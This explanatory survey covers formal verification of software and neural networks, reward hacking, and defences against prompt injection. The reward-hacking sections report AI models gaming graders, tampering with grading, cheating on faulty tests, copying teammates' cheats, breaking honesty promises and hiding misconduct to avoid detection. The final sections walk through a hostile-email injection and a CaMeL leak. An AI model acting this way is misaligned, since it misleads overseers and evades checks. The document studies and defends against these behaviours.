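EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the guarantee. The model covers a program that runs as a single thread, has a fixed memory budget and contains all its own code. The theorems do not apply to the many real programs that run several threads at once or load libraries while running. The proofs therefore mostly do not cover flaws that depend on the timing of two activities, such as the double withdrawal.

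Most people also run these libraries on other processors, in versions built without the extra crash checks. The proof is still good evidence about the source code in those versions, but it doesn't cover the compiler and processor they depend on. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem applies to the patched version, and users of the original still have the bug until the maintainers accept a repair.

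The figure of 239 includes only successes. Anthropic also released specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe, so the study is not evidence that the method works on every library with a fuzz test.

Lim and colleagues' more basic objection is that a fuzz test usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, so the theorem covers only that series. A typical fuzz test for their block-reading library would open a block, ask for up to 64 bytes once, and close it. On the first read *pos* is 0, so the copy stays within the block and the proof succeeds for every input up to 64 MB. But any program that reads twice can still trigger the flaw.

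Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz test with a program that treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close", and makes only the calls that the library's rules permit. A proof about this program covers every user who follows the rules. An AI agent works out the rules from the library's code and documentation, and the researchers check the result by hand. They have released such programs for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. The proofs will be harder, because the prover has to reason about call sequences of any length and about all the state the library keeps between calls.

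The block-reading library is an illustration, and Lim and colleagues do not say how many of the 123 libraries contain a flaw of this kind. Anthropic's own description limits the guarantee to the tested entry points. Lim and colleagues mainly warn that people may see a library called "verified" and assume that the verification covers their own program.

### Signal

The no-crash theorems don't cover secrecy, since a messaging program could send every message unencrypted and never crash. In November 2026, Google DeepMind tried to prove a much stronger specification for Signal, an app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents in a system called AlphaProof Code had verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

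This required several layers of proof. The bottom layer describes what each instruction does on AArch64, the processor design in most phones. The top layer consists of theorems about what an attacker can learn or forge. The agents had to show that the compiled program, instruction by instruction, carries out a protocol for which the theorems hold. The researchers used two kinds of adversary model for the top layer, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

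The first is symbolic, like the model in which Lowe found the attack on Needham-Schroeder. The agents used it to prove that the first secret two phones agree on, during the handshake, stays hidden from an attacker who later gets a quantum computer. This matters because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until such a computer exists.

The second is computational. Messages are strings of bits, the attacker can run any efficient algorithm, and the proof assumes that certain cryptographic building blocks are secure. It covers the handshake and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys during a conversation. The agents proved that messages stay confidential and authentic, that stealing today's keys does not expose earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a theft. These results hold only against attackers with ordinary computers.

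The proof is about 6.5 million lines of Lean according to the paper, and "over three million" according to the announcement. The difference matters little, because Lean's kernel checks every line. People have to judge the trusted base, which includes about 26,000 lines of security specifications and descriptions of machine instructions. That is only 0.4% of the proof's length, but it is still a lot to read carefully, and a mistake in it could make a theorem meaningless.

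The proofs succeeded, so the verified code has no flaw that breaks these theorems under their assumptions. To test whether the theorems were strict enough to rule out flaws, the researchers put two old bugs back into test versions of the program. In each case, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program broke one of the symbolic theorems. This is useful evidence that the specification rules out some flaws, although two bugs are a small sample and the researchers already knew what they were.

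The researchers verified a small command-line program, not the Signal app itself. The program uses Signal's code to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages. The proof doesn't cover group conversations or key generation, and an attacker who can predict a phone's keys doesn't need to break anything else. The work took four weeks, and the agents marked about 1% of the code for closer human review.

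### SymCrypt

AlphaProof Code worked on a compiled program after its developers had finished it, whereas Microsoft is making proofs part of development. The company is writing new parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and its cloud service Azure, in the programming language Rust. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes complete proofs for two algorithms, SHA-3 and ML-KEM. SHA-3 computes a short fingerprint of a file. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Test versions of Windows already use the verified code.

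For cryptography, the specification mostly exists already, because public standards define each algorithm step by step. Engineers copy the standard into Lean as literally as they can, so that a reviewer can compare the two line by line. The Lean version also runs, so the engineers can test it on the standard's official examples. A tool called Aeneas then translates the Rust code into Lean as well. One step of ML-KEM transforms a list of 256 numbers, and the theorem for it has roughly this form, for every valid list *a*:

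convert(code(*a*)) = standard(convert(*a*))

Here "code" is the translated Rust function and "standard" is the version copied from the standard. "Convert" turns the computer's list of numbers into the mathematical object that the standard describes. The two versions can work differently inside, which is important because the real code uses fast instructions specific to each type of processor. People wrote small models of some of those instructions and reviewed them carefully, so these models are part of the trusted base. The trusted base also includes Aeneas and the Rust compiler, since the proof is about the source code and not the compiled program.

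When a programmer changes the code, Microsoft can regenerate the Lean version and rerun the proof. If the proof fails, either it needs updating or the change has introduced an error. AI agents write and repair many of the proofs but do not need to touch the Rust code, so they cannot make a theorem true by altering the program. Microsoft also publishes each theorem with its conditions on a dashboard, so that a programmer who doesn't know Lean can spot a wrong condition or a guarantee that is too weak. The theorems are about correct results and do not, on their own, rule out timing leaks.

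### When an AI agent writes the model

For many languages and systems, no tool like Aeneas exists, or nobody has set one up. An AI agent can instead read the program and write a model of it. This is quick and finds real bugs, but the resulting proofs are harder to trust.

The largest example is *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), which used Claude Opus 5.5 agents to translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against real Python on at least 50,000 awkward inputs before trying to prove anything about it. If a statement was false, they proved that it was false. The project has produced 418 bug reports so far, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory when it runs ordinary code. By November 2026, the work covered 16% of CPython.

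Many of the first proofs were worthless. Andrews and Zhang had asked the agents to copy every function and prove at least one thing about each. The agents did so, but fewer than half of the functions passed a separate review. A typical theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero. A function that always crashes also satisfies this theorem, because it never returns a number.

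The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy each theorem. For the function that counts the numbers in a range, the theorem "it always returns the right count" passes this check because it would be false if the function crashed, returned 0 for very large ranges, or miscounted by one when counting down.

Even a strong theorem can be wrong about the real program. The copy of Python's JSON encoder, which turns data into text, assumed that the computer never runs out of memory, so a statement correctly proved about the copy was false for real Python. Andrews and Zhang therefore also test every accepted statement on real Python. When a reviewer finds that an accepted proof is wrong, they withdraw everything that depends on it. In one file of 39 functions, the number accepted rose to 35, fell to 29 and then reached 37 over nine reviews.

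Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that this problem is general. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but they cite independent evidence. In one test, researchers asked Claude to model the part of the Etcd database that keeps copies of its data consistent. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, generated specifications scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real system.

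An agent can also make a false statement provable by changing it slightly. In another of their examples, an AI system translated into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the Lean version could be proved.

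Tolmach and Klaus prefer to translate with a conventional program that follows fixed rules. Such a program can have bugs too, but fixing one rule corrects every model that used it, while each mistake by an AI agent has to be corrected separately. With either method, the software that runs the verified program must also be trusted, and *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in that software.

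### Bounds and cases in neural networks

A trained neural network needs no translation, because it is already a formula with known numbers. Many networks consist of sums and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula may be very long, but a tool can still calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs.

A tiny network shows the method:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), for *x* between 0 and 2

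Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest approach finds the range of each part separately. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2. The input to the second lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The network's output is the first ReLU minus the second, so it lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range includes values above 1.5, so the tool has to raise an alarm.

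The alarm is false. To reach 2, the first ReLU would need *x* = 2 while the second needed *x* ≤ 1, and the calculation ignored the fact that both use the same *x*. The tool can remove the error by splitting the problem at *x* = 1, where the second ReLU switches on:

- If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is 0, so *f*(*x*) = *x*, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If *x* is between 1 and 2, both ReLUs are on, so *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

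The true range is [0, 1], and the network meets its specification. If the specification had required an output of at most 0.9, the same split would have produced a genuine counterexample, *x* = 1.

The split helps because the formula in each case has no ReLUs left, so the tool can simplify it. But a network with 300 ReLUs could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid most of these by splitting only where a ReLU could be either on or off. In the example, *x* is never negative, so the first ReLU is always on and needs no split.

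Better bounds can remove even more cases. For any number *α* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at least *αz*. So in the example:

*f*(*x*) ≤ *x* − *α*(*x* − 1)

With *α* = 0, this gives only *f*(*x*) ≤ *x*, which can be as large as 2. With *α* = 1, the right-hand side is 1. For the lower limit, a straight line from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 2 lies on or above the second ReLU. The second ReLU is therefore at most *x*/2, so *f*(*x*) is at least *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2, which is never negative. A tool that chooses *α* well therefore finds the true range without splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2025, combines this kind of bound with splitting.

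An early success was Reluplex, a tool that Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues built in 2017 and applied to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft equipment, so researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and uses 300 ReLUs to choose among five kinds of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

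Reluplex proved several rules for these networks, including that they do not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within the stated range of distances and speeds. It also found a flaw in one network. When the two aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or report that the way is clear, but Reluplex produced an input for which it did neither. Reluplex ran out of time on some other questions. These were experimental networks, so the flaw did not endanger aircraft in service.

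Katz and colleagues also proved that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that most computer scientists think have none. The tools therefore do not contradict the theorems about undetectable backdoors, which rule out only efficient detectors. A tool that checks every case may find an input that a backdoor exploits, but it may take far too long.

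By 2025, the tools handled much larger networks than those in ACAS Xu. The competition's problems have included small vision transformers, controllers for machines, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers. However, a network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to check. If the input can vary only slightly, most ReLUs stay either on or off over the whole range and don't need to be split, so a large network with a narrow range of inputs can be easier to check than a small network with a wide range.

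Specifications for image classifiers are narrow in this way. A typical one requires the label for a particular photograph to stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A proof of this covers every such change to that photograph, but it doesn't cover other photographs or show that the label was right. The ACAS Xu rules could cover whole regions of the sky because their inputs were distances, angles and speeds, which aviation experts could use to specify what the aircraft should do.

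## Predicting what learning agents will do for reward, and testing the prediction

The ACAS Xu proofs checked networks that were already trained. Researchers can also try to predict what a learning system would do before it is built, using only a description of how it will be rewarded. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Reward hacking is possible wherever the agent can raise this number without producing the result the designers want.

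### Agents that tamper with their own observations

Ring and Orseau made an early prediction of this kind in 2011. They imagined a device called a delusion box, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes as a function *d* that sits between the environment and the agent. The environment sends an observation *o*ₑ, and the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*o*ₑ)

If the reward depends on what the agent sees, the agent can use the box to see whatever gives the most reward. A cleaning robot rewarded when its camera shows a clean floor could hold a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera.

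In Ring and Orseau's argument, an agent with the box gets a constant reward of 1, and an agent without it averages less than 1. The agent need not be sure that a box exists. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step by doing its task and estimates a 1% chance of finding a box if it spends 50 steps searching and earning nothing. The search gives up 50 × 0.6 = 30 in reward. If the agent has 10,000 steps in total, the expected gain from finding a box is 0.01 × 0.4 × 9,950 = 39.8, so the search is worthwhile. With only 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 3.8 and the agent does better to keep working. An agent that plans further ahead therefore has more reason to tamper.

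The prediction also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Ring and Orseau argued that agents built to earn reward, to reach a goal quickly or to predict their own observations would all use the box. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they expected the predicting agent to use it because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. They thought an agent built to seek new knowledge would not use it consistently, presumably because it learns little from pictures it has chosen itself.

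*Model-based Utility Functions* points out that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. They also describe idealised agents that calculate the best course of action, which no trained network does exactly.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, developed a way to look for such problems in a drawing of the system. A causal influence diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one for its reward, and others for anything relevant in between. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The agent can have an incentive to control something, *X*, when a path along the arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the reward:

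decision → *X* → reward

The agent needs the first arrow to be able to influence *X* and the second to have a reason to. The delusion box fits this pattern because the agent's decision affects its observations, which affect its reward.

The 2019 definition was looser, requiring only that the agent would earn more if it could set *X* however it liked. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this overstates the agent's incentives, because it counts events that the agent cannot bring about. For example, rain might increase a video site's clicks, but the site can't cause rain. The 2020 paper gives a test that works for any diagram with a single decision.

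Suppose a social network's recommender chooses a ten-week plan for one user, with 100 posts a week, and its reward is the number of clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → later opinions
- posts → clicks
- later opinions → clicks

The path posts → later opinions → clicks means the recommender can have an incentive to change what the user thinks. Whether it does depends on the click rates. Suppose the user at first clicks on 50% of balanced posts and 30% of extreme ones. A week of extreme posts changes the user's opinions, and from then on the user clicks on 80% of extreme posts.

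| Plan | Actual clicks | Clicks expected from the original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced posts | 10 × 50 = 500 | 10 × 50 = 500 |
| Extreme posts | 30 + (9 × 80) = 750 | 10 × 30 = 300 |

If the reward is actual clicks, the best plan is to make the user more extreme, although nobody asked for that. The designers can instead score each plan by the clicks it would have received from someone with the user's original opinions. This cuts the path from the user's later opinions to the reward, and the balanced plan wins by 500 clicks to 300.

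The repair removes the incentive, but posts may still change opinions as a side effect. The repair also requires an estimate of clicks that the user never made. If the company keeps updating its record of the "original" opinions from recent clicks, the path comes back, because posts change opinions, opinions change clicks, clicks change the record, and the record changes the reward.

Like a protocol model, a diagram can reveal only what someone has put into it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) compares two diagrams of one situation that differ by a single arrow from *X* to the reward. If *X* does affect the reward, only the diagram with the arrow reveals the incentive. A path also doesn't guarantee that the incentive is strong enough to matter. If extreme posts raised the user's click rate only from 30% to 40%, the extreme plan would earn 390 clicks and the recommender would choose balanced posts,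 but the diagram would be the same.

### Why a prediction may deserve little credence

One can easily draw a worrying path through almost any system, so a sceptic can reasonably give little credence to a predicted failure until someone demonstrates it, especially if the prediction assumes an agent that maximises reward perfectly.

The objection has a technical basis, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward, and this need not produce a system that pursues reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a model can consistently earn high reward without having any concept of reward. It cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations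 that training might favour, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

Experiments can now answer part of this objection. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models on four games with built-in loopholes, one of which let a model tamper with its reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to, so the predicted kind of flaw does occur in trained models. Because the researchers built the loopholes in deliberately, the result doesn't indicate how common the flaw is in ordinary training.

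### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether ordinary training makes models care about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. This is hard to test because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

They separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then write code, and the researchers measure how often each uses the first style:

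gap = (rate when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferred style. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better.

Stating the preferences in the prompt might have let a capable model recognise the test. The researchers also found that the documents had to describe two opposed parties, because when they covered only one, models assumed that the others would agree with it. To validate the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

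They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during training. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

In a further test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke it.

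| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did with documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task. Its honesty in the other case seems to have depended on the belief that honesty would score well.

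In a separate comparison, the researchers tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original and 86 points for the version trained to cheat.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend was stronger on some tests than others, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. That was one person's course project, so it is only modest evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

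Some models go further and interfere with the grading. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions looked for the grader's files in up to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Ring and Orseau's argument did not include anyone who might check, so their agents had no reason to hide what they were doing.

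### Cheating that spreads between agents

The o3 study looked at one model at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one of them cheats.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code to fit particular tests and had to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent would fail the test or report it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. About 80% of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

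Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The teams had been told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and Vaid found that this one sentence was the cause. When agents working alone were given the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. Of the agents who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

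A causal influence diagram would have identified the incentive, because a path runs from the agent's code through the faulty test to acceptance. But the path is the same whether or not a teammate has cheated, so the diagram could not have predicted the jump from 4% to 94%. It also could not have predicted how much models differ:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
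| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, but it may not do so in other settings. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the record gives them code that passes the test. The second reason would explain why a rejected cheat still spreads.

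Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after the code passes hidden tests. Anyone who can add an entry to such a record could also plant the first cheat, as Vaid did in most of the experiments.

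Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Where they posted warnings, it was 12% at the end. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

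It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Within a single conversation, agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Every task in the study was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates can't be applied to other work.

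### Cheating rates across models

Knowing who made a model is not enough to predict how often it will cheat. Vaid found that when the record contained one accepted cheat, the cheating rate was 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, both from OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues cite a comparison on other tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software. Sol also hid code in its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained, so hidden tests are not a complete defence.

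Such figures depend on which scenarios the testers choose and on how well they detect cheating. The UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, used a language model to read each tested model's full reasoning and actions. The institute estimated how many cases this monitor missed by checking it against cheating that people had found, and it treats its results as lower bounds. The same caution applies to a very low rate in any test, since some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

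### Predicting which traits training will favour

Measurements like these describe existing models, but a developer would rather know in advance which kinds of training make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research took part in the work.

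The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics that shows how such a pressure works in a simple case. Suppose a trait appears in a share *π* of a model's attempts at a task, and those attempts score *g* higher than the rest. The training method compares each attempt with the average. Attempts with the trait score *g*(1 − *π*) above average, and the others score *gπ* below it. Each group also counts in proportion to its size, so training pushes the trait up by *π* × *g*(1 − *π*) and pushes the alternatives down by the same amount. Adding the two gives

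change in log-odds per batch ≈ 2*kgπ*(1 − *π*)

where *k* measures how strongly training changes the model, and the log-odds, ln(*π*/(1 − *π*)), is a way of expressing the share *π*. The change is about 25 times faster for a trait in half of all attempts than for one in 1% of them. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it scores well.

The Beam researchers fitted the constant to one training run. They predicted changes in behaviour more accurately when they combined how common a trait was beforehand with how well it scored.

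Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. The Beam equation can illustrate why. Let 2*kg* be 0.1 and training last 1,200 batches. In each environment, 10% of attempts use a habit that works only there. Another 1% use a general strategy of working out what the grader checks and doing that.

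- **With one environment,** the local habit reaches half of all attempts after about 133 batches. Most attempts then score well anyway, so the general strategy has little advantage left.
- **With 20 environments,** each local habit gets only 60 batches and rises to about 18%. The general strategy can gain in all 1,200 batches, and needs about 1,080 to reach half.

The calculation treats each trait separately and assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the next. If it doesn't, the general strategy loses its advantage.

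*Physics of RL* had already reached the same hypothesis from a different toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

Van der Weij and colleagues have checked their framework on several training pipelines and models, so it is more than a toy model. But evidence that the framework describes how traits change supports the prediction about variety less strongly than a direct test would. The o3 results fit the prediction but can't confirm it, because the late version had received more training as well as any variety that came with it. The comparison of Olmo 3 before and after training has the same problem. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of compute for each, and then measure how far each copy sides with its grader.

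## Models of AI agents that read untrusted text

Reward hacking begins with an agent's own training, but an agent that doesn't reward hack can still do harm if an outsider gives it orders. In prompt injection, the outsider puts an instruction in an email, web page or file and waits for an agent to read it.

The flaw comes from how agents work, as described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The agent's software keeps a list of messages: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the result of every tool used. At each step, it joins the list into one string of text and sends it to the language model, which replies with an answer or a request to use another tool. The string shows where each message came from, but nothing forces the model to treat an email as information rather than an order.

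Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, or filter them out before the model reads them. Both measures make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. Neither can be proven to work, because there is no exact specification of which text an agent should obey. Researchers have got around this by asking where the text came from, which often has an exact answer.

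### Labels

Their method, information-flow control, dates back to at least 1976. It attaches a label to every value the agent handles. In Costa and colleagues' version, the label has two parts:

- **Integrity:** "untrusted" if an attacker could have influenced the value, and "trusted" otherwise.
- **Readers:** the people who may see the value.

If the agent combines two values, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it:

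readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Whatever the language model writes gets the combined label of everything in its conversation, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output. Before each tool call, a conventional program checks two rules that the model cannot override. The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it.

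The second rule also catches honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him unpublished sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

The adversary in this model can plant text in anything the agent fetches from an untrusted source and can see the effects of some tool calls. The adversary cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions or the labels.

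### A hostile email

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise her new emails and then send the budget file to Bob. Only Alice and Bob may read the file. In one of the emails, Mallory tells the agent to send Mallory the file too.

| Step | No rules | Rules, with one label for the whole conversation | Rules, with the data hidden from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the emails | Model reads Mallory's order | Model reads it, and the conversation becomes untrusted | Model sees only the name "email_1" |
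| Open the file | Model reads the file | Only Alice may now read the conversation | Model sees only the name "file_1" |
| Send the file to Bob | Sent | Blocked | Sent |
| Send the file to Mallory | Sent | Blocked | Model never asks for this |

With one label for the whole conversation, the rules block both the theft and the job Alice wanted done. Mallory's email makes the conversation untrusted, so the agent can no longer take any consequential action. Bob can also no longer be shown the conversation, because he was not allowed to see Mallory's email to Alice.

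Hiding the data from the model solves both problems. The model can have the software send file_1 to Bob without reading the file or the email. Its conversation stays trusted, and the file's permitted readers are still Alice and Bob. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. Mallory can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the second model leave it empty, but can't make the agent send anything. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this division of work in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern.

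### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 turned the pattern into working agents. In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model writes a complete Python program from the user's request before the agent fetches any data. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against the rules. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL treats the language model as a black box, so a company can use it without access to the model's internals.

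FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides a value only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the planner still sees harmless details. When the planner needs to learn something from hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, FIDES can have the second model answer only "yes" or "no". An attacker may be able to change the answer, but a one-bit answer can't contain an instruction, so a company may decide to let the planner act on it.

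Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. None succeeded with the rules switched on, after the researchers removed cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed without attacks.

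| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Rules, with one label for the whole conversation | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Rules, with FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers part of the loss everywhere except travel, where the rules permitted most of the actions anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden values. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models won't recover all of the loss, however, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

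Both systems depend on correct labels, which people or programs have to supply. Costa and colleagues assumed that only an email's sender and recipients could read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. Microsoft (2026) released FIDES in May as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and GitHub's command-line coding agent also has an experimental version. GitHub's labels mark everything from a public code repository as untrusted and everything from a private one as trusted, so the agent will trust a stranger's text if an employee pastes it into a private repository.

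### What the guarantees leave out

Costa and colleagues show that labels can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly into something an outsider can see. Explicit secrecy does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent emails Bob only when Alice's balance is high, anyone who sees that an email was sent learns that the balance is high, whatever the email says. The researchers considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would let the agent do almost nothing visible after reading a secret.

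CaMeL is designed to track such choices, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in its tracking. One gap needs only three steps. The program starts with two public values, *p* and *q*, both set to "yes".

1. If the balance is high, set *p* to "no".
2. If *p* is "yes", set *q* to "no".
3. If *q* is "yes", send an email.

If the balance is high, step 1 changes *p* and labels it secret. Step 2 then does nothing, so *q* is still "yes" and public, and CaMeL allows the email. If the balance is low, step 2 sets *q* to "no" and no email goes out. The email therefore reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL does not detect this leak because it labels only the values that a run changes. The counterexample is a pair of runs, as with the encryption routine whose timing depends on its key.

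Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which this cannot happen. Their theorem, which Lean has checked, covers every program in the language, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. Roughly, it states that changing a secret does not change the probability of anything an outsider can see, apart from whether the program finishes. It also protects trusted actions from untrusted data. The theorem assumes that the language model's replies follow fixed probabilities for a given conversation.

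An agent must sometimes use untrusted data, for example to pay a friend whose bank details are on a website. The language has an explicit command for this, "endorse", which the planning model must place in the program before the agent reads any outside data. A reviewer can find every exception by searching the program for that command.

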